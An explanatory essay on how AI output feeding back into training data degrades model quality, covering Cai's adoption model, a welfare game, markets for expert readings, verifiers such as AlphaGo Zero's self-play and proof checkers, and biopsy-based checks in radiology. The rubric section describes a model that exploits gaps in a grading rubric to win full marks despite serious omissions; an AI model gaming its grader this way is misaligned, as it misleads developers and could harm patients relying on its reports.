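*Generative AI and Data Quality* (Cai, 2026) considers an AI system whose accuracy can decline. Firms try to match a changing target, using either a worker or an AI system. The worker relies on fresh evidence. The AI system has some fresh evidence too, but also draws on a record of everyone's past actions, which makes it more accurate when that record is good. Later AI systems learn from the firms' actions.

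When an AI's answer comes mostly from old records already in the dataset, adding it to the dataset contributes little, so it is less useful for training. As more firms adopt AI, the dataset gains less new information and falls behind the target, which makes AI less accurate. Some firms then return to human workers.

Cai sets the quality of the AI's fresh evidence at 8% of a human's. After a large one-time fall in the cost of AI, adoption rises to almost 100% and later settles at about 70% according to the paper's introduction, or about 75% according to its results section. Cai therefore concludes that declining data quality could reverse roughly 30% of the initial displacement of workers.

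The published formulas imply that recorded AI output is worth even less than 8%, because most of each answer repeats old information. With the paper's parameters, an AI record adds under 2% as much precision to the dataset as a human one. In the long run, the AI's squared error is more than 50% larger than a worker's. Most firms still use the AI because it is cheaper, so its continued popularity would not be evidence that the data problem had gone away.

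#### Where the 8% comes from

The 8% is an inference from early experiments in which image generators trained repeatedly on their own output. In three studies, a standard measure of image error rose by about 300%, over 400% and over 700%. Cai matched the smallest rise, which makes 8% an upper estimate if these experiments are the right guide.

There are good reasons to doubt that they are. The loops used no human images after the first round, but developers can keep their archives. The calibration also attributes the whole decline to a lack of fresh information in the AI's output. Narrow sampling and training errors can cause a similar decline, and developers can reduce both without hiring anyone. If these problems caused much of the decline, the true figure would be higher than 8%. When Cai set the two qualities equal, the 30% reversal disappeared.

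The estimate of how fast the target changes is also weak, because it comes from fluctuations in economic output, which have no obvious connection to how often the right way to read an X-ray changes. Cai acknowledges that the 8% applies only to generative tasks and may already be rising with models that reason, and that AI could contribute much more new information in scientific search. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than the 30% figure.

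In another extension, each firm blends a human answer with an AI answer, much as a radiologist edits a draft. Data quality still declines, but less than when firms must choose one or the other. This result is probably too optimistic for radiology, because workers in the model form an independent judgement before blending. The mammography readers who followed wrong suggestions had not kept their judgement independent.

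#### Why competition changes the policy

In a competitive market, AI suppliers charge what the service costs, and nobody considers how using AI affects future data. Firms therefore use too much AI, and a tax would improve the outcome. A tax is still the right policy when there are a few large suppliers, if they consider only current profits.

A single supplier that plans ahead raises its price to protect the data, because poor data would eventually reduce demand for its product. But it also raises its price because it has no competitors. In Cai's calculations, the two increases together restrict AI use too much, so the government should subsidise AI by about 11% of the price at first and about 3% in the long run.

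Suppliers of drafting software compete with each other in 2026, so the market is closer to the case that supports a tax. But a tax on every use would treat a hospital that reserves 5% of its films for unaided reading almost the same as one that reserves none. Paying for verified unaided readings would address the missing data more directly.

### Losses inside firms and teams

Data can also become scarce because employers stop passing on skill. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Enrique Ide in which firms automate entry-level tasks. Novices then work less with experts and learn less of their unwritten knowledge, which can slow long-run growth. An employer has limited reason to prevent this, since a junior it trains at its own expense may leave for a competitor. Cai (2026) summarises a related paper, *The AI Skill Trap*, in which workers come to depend on AI and never build expertise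 because nobody takes account of the effect on data quality.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) uses a game to describe the same conflict between private and shared interests. Two people produce something together and split the benefit equally. Each can do their part by hand, use AI or do nothing, and the AI's output gets worse as more of the population uses it.

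In one of the paper's examples, doing the work by hand costs 2 and using AI costs 1.5. Without AI, everyone works by hand and has a net payoff of 2.5. With AI, half the population switches and everyone's payoff falls to 2.25. Someone who switches saves the full 0.5 but bears only half of the resulting loss in quality, and their partner bears the rest. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when people would have done the task without it and some still do it by hand in the long run.

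The theorem applies to tasks where AI output strongly degrades later models, such as journalism and fiction. The paper puts AI-assisted diagnosis among the tasks with weak degradation, where AI is beneficial if its savings outweigh the loss in quality, though it warns that this may change as AI text enters medical records. The game also leaves out a developer's options to keep using an older model or pay people for new data.

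### Paying experts for data

Cai also leaves out a market for data, arguing that buyers would find quality hard to judge. But AI developers do pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals, often through contracting firms, to write example answers, grade a model's answers and correct its mistakes. Total spending on this work would be a poor measure of how much fresh expert data it produces, because experts who grade or correct an answer have already seen what the model wrote.

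#### Buyers who can't tell what they are buying

Suppose a report that a radiologist writes unaided is worth $100 to a developer and costs the radiologist $60 in time, while a model-written one is worth $5 and costs almost nothing to produce. A developer that can't tell them apart will pay no more than their average value. If more than 42% of the reports on offer are model-written, that average is below $60 and honest radiologists stop selling, which is the adverse selection problem Cai has in mind.

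An estimated 33% to 46% of the crowd workers in the 2023 study described earlier had used a language model, a range that includes this break-even point. Professionals with a reputation to protect may cheat less, but they also have more to gain from saving an hour. Developers can have experts work in software that records how they reached an answer, or ask a second expert to repeat a random sample of the work. A hospital can show how its experts worked more easily than a freelancer can, because its reading software can log whether a draft was on the screen.

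The developer has to recover the cost of expert data from its customers, who may not be able to recognise a better model either. If hospitals test products against their own reports, which were written with help from models, a model that shares the errors in those reports can outscore a correct one. A developer that pays for unaided readings could then lose customers to one that doesn't. Independent test sets would therefore help create demand for expert data, as well as measure its effect.

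A developer is more willing to pay for readings if it owns them exclusively and its rivals can't use them. But many developers could use the same readings, so if five each buy their own version, they pay five times for nearly the same information. If one shares its data, the others can use it without paying. Joint purchase by hospitals or a public body would avoid the duplication if someone could persuade enough of them to contribute.

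#### Buying skill that somebody else has formed

Even an efficient market for radiologists' readings might not pay for their training. A developer can hire a radiologist for 20 hours because hospitals and the radiologist have already put years into that training. The fee covers only those hours, and few people would enter a profession for such occasional work.

Suppose a radiologist earns 95% of their income from patient care and 5% from data work. If automation reduced the patient-care income by 30%, data work would have to pay nearly seven times as much to make up the difference. Pay could rise that much if expert data became scarce enough, but only after the shortage had begun, and new specialists would take many years to train.

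Investors may not wait that long. At Cai's discount rate of 4% a year, $100 in ten years is worth about $66 today. To an investor who requires a 20% annual return, it is worth about $16. Developers will more readily pay to fix a failure customers are complaining about than to train radiologists for the 2040s.

Data work could preserve some skill if it resembled practice. A radiologist who read films unaided and later learned what the patients had would keep using their judgement. Grading written answers at home, without learning how any patient fared, would preserve much less skill. Such grading would also add little about a new disease, because experts first have to learn about it from patients. A developer can't buy thousands of sound descriptions of how the disease looks until doctors have seen enough cases.

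Buying readings from hospitals would therefore support expertise better than hiring freelancers. The films would come from current patients, so radiologists could compare their answers with later scans, and juniors could take part under supervision. But if the price covers only a senior radiologist's time, the hospital gets no money to teach a junior. A developer has little reason to pay more, since the radiologist it helped to train could later sell readings to its competitors.

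## Which tasks can do without fresh expert data

In some fields, models already learn without fresh expert data by using a *verifier*: a test, proof checker, measurement or person that can establish whether an output is right. If the verifier is cheap, accurate and independent of the model, the model can keep improving through many generations of training on its own output.

### Go with and without human games

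The board game Go is the strongest case against the claim that models depend on fresh expert data, because DeepMind built Go programs both with and without data from human players. It first trained AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. It then improved the program through games against itself.

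In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with random moves and had only the rules to go on. Its training repeated four steps:

1. In each position, the network computes a probability p for every possible move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. A search program uses these numbers to explore 1,600 continuations, which usually produces better move probabilities, π.
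3. The program plays a move according to π and continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

Leaving out a small penalty on large internal numbers, the loss for each position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The second term has the same form as the loss for a model that drafts X-ray reports, except that the search program's choice replaces the radiologist's.

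AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Part of that margin came from DeepMind's redesign of the network rather than from dropping human games. Two of the design changes each added about 600 Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the new design only on human moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

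The imitator never went on to play against itself, so the test does not show that human games are a bad starting point. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, did beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same basic method plus human data. The imitator agreed with experts more often but was the weaker player, which is the more useful result for anyone evaluating a medical model.

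### Why a win adds information

A perfect imitator plays an inferior move as often as experts do, just as it copies radiologists' omissions, because nothing in the records marks the move as inferior. A model that also learns from wins and losses can correct this. Each result gives it at most one bit of information about a whole game, but over millions of games it learns to play the moves that tend to lose less often.

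AlphaGo Zero trained only on synthetic data, like the X-ray loops that collapsed, but the rules of Go determined who won each game, and the network could not change them. Search also gave the network better moves to learn from than its own. The larger network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is slightly below the rating of the 2015 version of AlphaGo.

This isn't possible in radiology. A computer can easily start a new game of Go, but it can't create a new patient and find out what was wrong with them.

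### Code tests and formal proofs

Programming and mathematics are closer to Go. A computer can run a piece of code on inputs for which the right output is known. If a mathematician states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can confirm that each step of a proposed proof follows from the earlier ones. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) cites two projects that used such checks to select training data. One discarded machine-written code that failed, and the other used a deduction program to verify solutions to Olympiad geometry problems. In a related method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the developer samples several answers to a problem and adjusts the model to make those that pass more likely.

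These checks can also help when the task changes. When a programming library changes, old Stack Overflow answers may stop working, but a developer can install the new version, have the model write code for it and see what runs. The new information then comes from the library. For this kind of question, the decline in public answers matters less than one would expect from the posting figures.

A solution can pass a test and still be wrong. If a test checks only that a function sorts the list 3, 1, 2, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. Tests may also miss security flaws or code that the next programmer can't understand. A proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches the problem the mathematician had in mind or was worth proving. People still have to choose the problems and specify what counts as success, but they don't have to supply the solutions.

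### How good a verifier has to be

Filtering changes recursive training in a simple way. The model generates many outputs, the verifier rejects some, and the developer trains the next model on the rest. Feng and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. Suppose a share p of the model's answers is wrong, and the verifier passes a share φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. The new training set then contains right and wrong answers in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ. Right answers are the majority if

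p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

| Verifier | Right answers passed (φ) | Wrong answers passed (ψ) | Highest error rate it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Weak | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Good | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

For simple yes-or-no classifiers with unlimited data, the paper proves that the next model is right about everything below this limit and wrong about everything above it. The change is sudden because, as in the deference example, the retrained model adopts whichever label is in the majority.

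A model whose answers are mostly wrong can therefore produce a good successor. But the theorem assumes that the verifier is equally likely to catch every wrong answer, which is not true of radiologists who edit drafts. An average ψ of 10% gives no protection against a type of error that always gets through.

#### The eigenvalue experiment

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix and that ordinary software can calculate. They trained a model on 200,000 solved examples, and its answers were within 1% of the correct value on 20.2% of problems. When it generated 50 candidates per problem, at least one was right on 60.4% of problems. The candidate it rated most probable was right on only 19.2%, so its ratings did not help it pick out the right ones.

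A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers still did worse than the original model. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. A verifier that passed every right answer and about half of the wrong ones was enough for the new model to beat the original.

That is less strict than the theorem, which would require a verifier to pass at most a quarter of the wrong answers from a model that errs 80% of the time. One possible reason is that wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, so they don't add up to a single rival answer, as wrong answers do in a yes-or-no task.

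#### Hard problems pass less often

Even a perfect verifier can remove rare cases. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 90% of attempts and a hard one in 1%. After 100 attempts at each, the filtered data contain about 90 correct answers to the easy problem and one to the hard problem, so the hard problem's share falls from half of the attempts to about 1% of the filtered data. A developer can keep the same number of correct answers for each problem, but there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts at the hard one produce none. If the model never solves it, the developer needs a demonstration from somewhere else.

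### What happens to the verifier's own mistakes

Feng and colleagues studied a single round of retraining. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines many rounds with an imperfect verifier. In its linear model, the verifier accepts data that are close enough to its predictions. Each round of filtering pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate of the truth, including any error in that estimate. Accumulating data without a verifier can keep the error from growing, but it brings no lasting improvement because it lacks this pull.

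Suppose, for example, that the model's first estimate of a healthy heart's width is 0.50 cm too low, the verifier's is 0.30 cm too high, and each round closes 30% of the gap between them.

| Round | Model's error (cm) | Distance from the verifier (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.56 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.39 |
| 3 | +0.03 | 0.27 |
| 5 | +0.17 | 0.13 |
| 10 | +0.28 | 0.02 |

The model performs best after three rounds of retraining and then gets worse, but a developer who tested it with the verifier would see improvement in every round. A stricter verifier brings the model to the same final error sooner. If the model had started only 0.10 cm off, retraining would have left it worse than before.

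Yi and colleagues found similar early gains in a program that draws handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own drawings, keeping the 10% of drawings of each digit that a second program, the verifier, rated most realistic. The standard measure of image error fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a program trained on 60,000 real images. Retraining without the filter caused severe damage. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed. Even the strong verifier tended to reject the variants that were hardest to draw.

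However, the strong verifier had learned from all 60,000 real images, so the loop transferred information from those images to a program that had seen only 500 of them. The news experiments in both papers also relied on human data, since the best verifier compared each machine-written summary with a human summary of the same article. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, a model trained on the top 12.5% of the machine's summaries did better than one trained on the entire human set. This is good evidence that selection works, but it required a human summary of every article.

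A filter might need human labels only at the start. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to select data, using labels that people or a machine supply in the first few rounds. They prove that a filter prevents collapse without ever-larger samples if it keeps moving the model back towards the truth. In practice, the filter moves the model towards an estimate based on the samples labelled "good", so wrong or outdated labels will move it in the wrong direction. The experiments used machine labels and statistical distributions much simpler than X-ray reports.

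### Al-Dahle's argument about professional work

In May 2026, Airbnb's chief technology officer, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who according to Airbnb previously led generative AI at Meta, argued in VentureBeat that professional work lacks the conditions that made self-play succeed. In the article, which AI Nexus Daily reposted as *The enterprise risk nobody is modeling*, he contrasts the fixed rules and clear results of Go with fields where people keep rewriting the rules. Legislatures pass new laws, and a legal strategy that worked in 2022 may fail once courts change their interpretation. It may take years to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Without a stable setting and a clear result, he concludes, developers need human evaluators, and companies are automating the junior jobs in which people acquire that judgement.

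AlphaGo Zero would have been a better example than Move 37 of what a program can learn without human games. He credits self-play for Move 37, AlphaGo's famous surprise against Lee Sedol in 2016, but that version of AlphaGo had first learned from human games. He also writes that big technology companies have halved their hiring of new graduates since 2019. Gülen (2026), in *Airbnb tech chief warns of an invisible AI hollowing out effect*, attributes that fall to automation, but AI is unlikely to account for all of it because the fall is measured from three years before ChatGPT's release.

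Changing rules alone do not make experts necessary either. Software changes constantly, but developers can often learn about a change by running code. Experts are harder to replace when rules change and results also arrive late. If a legal rule has a 20% chance of changing each year and a case takes three years to resolve, only about 51% (0.8³) of the results will concern a rule that is still in force. A developer could collect thousands of verdicts and still have little evidence about the current law. An experienced lawyer can give an opinion on it today, although that opinion may be wrong.

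Al-Dahle doesn't measure how much model quality depends on human evaluators, and he acknowledges that researchers may find a way to do without them. His argument is strongest for work such as litigation, where people can give opinions long before results are known.

### Rubrics and AI feedback

The most common reply is that a model can evaluate the answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model grades another model's answers, often according to written principles, and the developer trains on the grades. A *rubric* is a list of criteria more specific than such principles. One for chest X-ray reports might give points for stating where each tube ends and deduct points for reporting a finding that the film doesn't show.

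Rubrics greatly reduce the expert time needed per example. A radiologist could spend two hours writing one that a model then applies to 100,000 reports. When a guideline changes, the radiologist can edit a line instead of waiting for new examples to accumulate in the archive. Al-Dahle accepts that these methods substantially reduce the need for human evaluators. But he objects that a rubric covers only what its author knew to measure, so a model trained hard against it will satisfy the rubric and may still be wrong.

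The more answers a developer searches through, the more likely they are to select a flawed one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a gap in the rubric and gets full marks despite a serious omission, while answers that don't exploit it always lose a point or two. If the developer keeps the best of 10 answers, the chance of selecting a flawed one is about 1%. With the best of 1,000, it is 63%. Better search made AlphaGo Zero stronger, but it makes this model worse. An expert who reads the winning answers can spot the gap and add a criterion, but experts have to keep doing this because further training may lead the model to exploit another gap.

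#### When a model grader agrees with experts

Developers often judge a model grader by how often it agrees with experts, which can be misleading when most answers are right. If 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong, a grader that passes every report agrees with a perfect expert 95% of the time but filters out no errors. A second grader that passes 95% of the right reports and rejects 80% of the wrong ones agrees slightly less often, about 94% of the time, but by Feng's formula it could handle a model that was wrong in up to 83% of cases. The first grader's limit is 50%, the same as with no filter.

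Real experts also disagree, as the radiologists who re-read the Mayo Clinic's reports did. A grader that has learned one radiologist's judgements well may therefore score poorly when tested against another's.

A stronger model is not necessarily a better grader. In the news experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama 3 select summaries written by the older Llama 2. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were little better than random. Training on Llama 2's own selections worked better and produced a model that outperformed the original. This was probably because Llama 2 favoured examples that were easy to learn, and its selection covered many articles that were not in its first training set. It had not necessarily become good at recognising its own mistakes.

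A developer needs to know how often the grader passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones, for each important type of answer. Experts whom developers already pay to grade answers could measure this on a sample, preferably before seeing the model's grades. Rubrics and AI feedback can thus replace much routine expert work, but someone independent still has to check the grader.

### Biopsies and follow-up

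Medicine has some verifiers that don't depend on a radiologist's opinion. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on an X-ray is cancer, and a patient's later illness can reveal a cancer that everyone missed. Developers could train a model on these results instead of on radiologists' reports, and it might then surpass the radiologists, as AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players.

The problem is that doctors test the patients who already look ill. Suppose 10,000 people have chest X-rays and 100 of them have lung cancer. Radiologists flag 80 of the cancers, along with 400 healthy people, and all 480 have further tests. Of the 9,520 people they did not flag, 5% have a CT scan for some other reason, and these scans reveal, on average, one of the 20 missed cancers.

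| | Cancers flagged | Cancers not flagged | Apparent share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Patients with a test result | 80 | 1 | 99% |

In the records, radiologists appear to have detected almost every cancer. Training a new model on these records would give it 400 examples of false alarms but only one of a missed cancer, so it would mainly learn to raise fewer false alarms. When He and colleagues retrained models on X-ray reports the models had written, omissions were the larger danger. These test results would do little to correct such errors. If the model's drafts led radiologists to flag fewer cancers, fewer patients would have biopsies, and the next set of results would include even fewer of the missed cancers.

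If the 5% were a random sample, developers could count each cancer found there as 20, which would give the right total on average. But with only one such cancer, the estimate would be very unreliable. Scanning everyone would solve that problem, but it would be expensive and expose people to extra radiation. Doctors can't reasonably take biopsies from thousands of people with no sign of disease.

Follow-up can reveal some of the missed cancers. If 15 of the 20 patients return with symptoms within two years, developers can retrieve the original films and use them as examples of missed cancers. These examples are especially valuable because they don't depend on the model's or the radiologist's judgement. But they can arrive up to two years late, and some of the tumours may not have been visible on the first film. Patients also move to other hospitals or die of something else. A small collapsed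 lung may heal within days and leave no later evidence.

A biopsy also shifts part of the judgement to another expert, the pathologist who interprets the tissue. If pathologists start working from a model's drafts, the model could influence their answers too. A cancer diagnosis is also only one part of an X-ray report. A biopsy can't establish whether the report should have mentioned a harmless scar or described the heart as slightly enlarged. Radiologists, and the doctors who rely on their reports, decide what a good report contains.

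Expert demonstrations are easiest to replace in the first three tasks below. In the others, checks can replace some demonstrations, but experts still supply the judgements that can't be checked against a timely result.

| Task | Can the outcome be checked? | How soon? | How often does the standard change? | Who sets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Yes | At the end of the game | Almost never | The rules of the game |
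| Proving a formally stated theorem | Yes, but not whether the statement is the intended one | Usually seconds or minutes | Rarely | The rules of the proof system, with mathematicians choosing the statements |
| Writing code to a specification | Only the behaviour that the tests cover | Seconds to hours | With new software versions and requirements | Programmers and their users |
| Detecting lung cancer on an X-ray | Mostly in patients whom doctors test or follow up | Days to years | Occasionally, as definitions of disease change | Pathologists and medical bodies |
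| Writing a full X-ray report | In part | Days to years, or never | With new diseases, devices and guidelines | Radiologists and the doctors who use the reports |
| Advising on a lawsuit | In part, if the case reaches a decision | Months to years | With new laws and rulings | Legislatures and courts |
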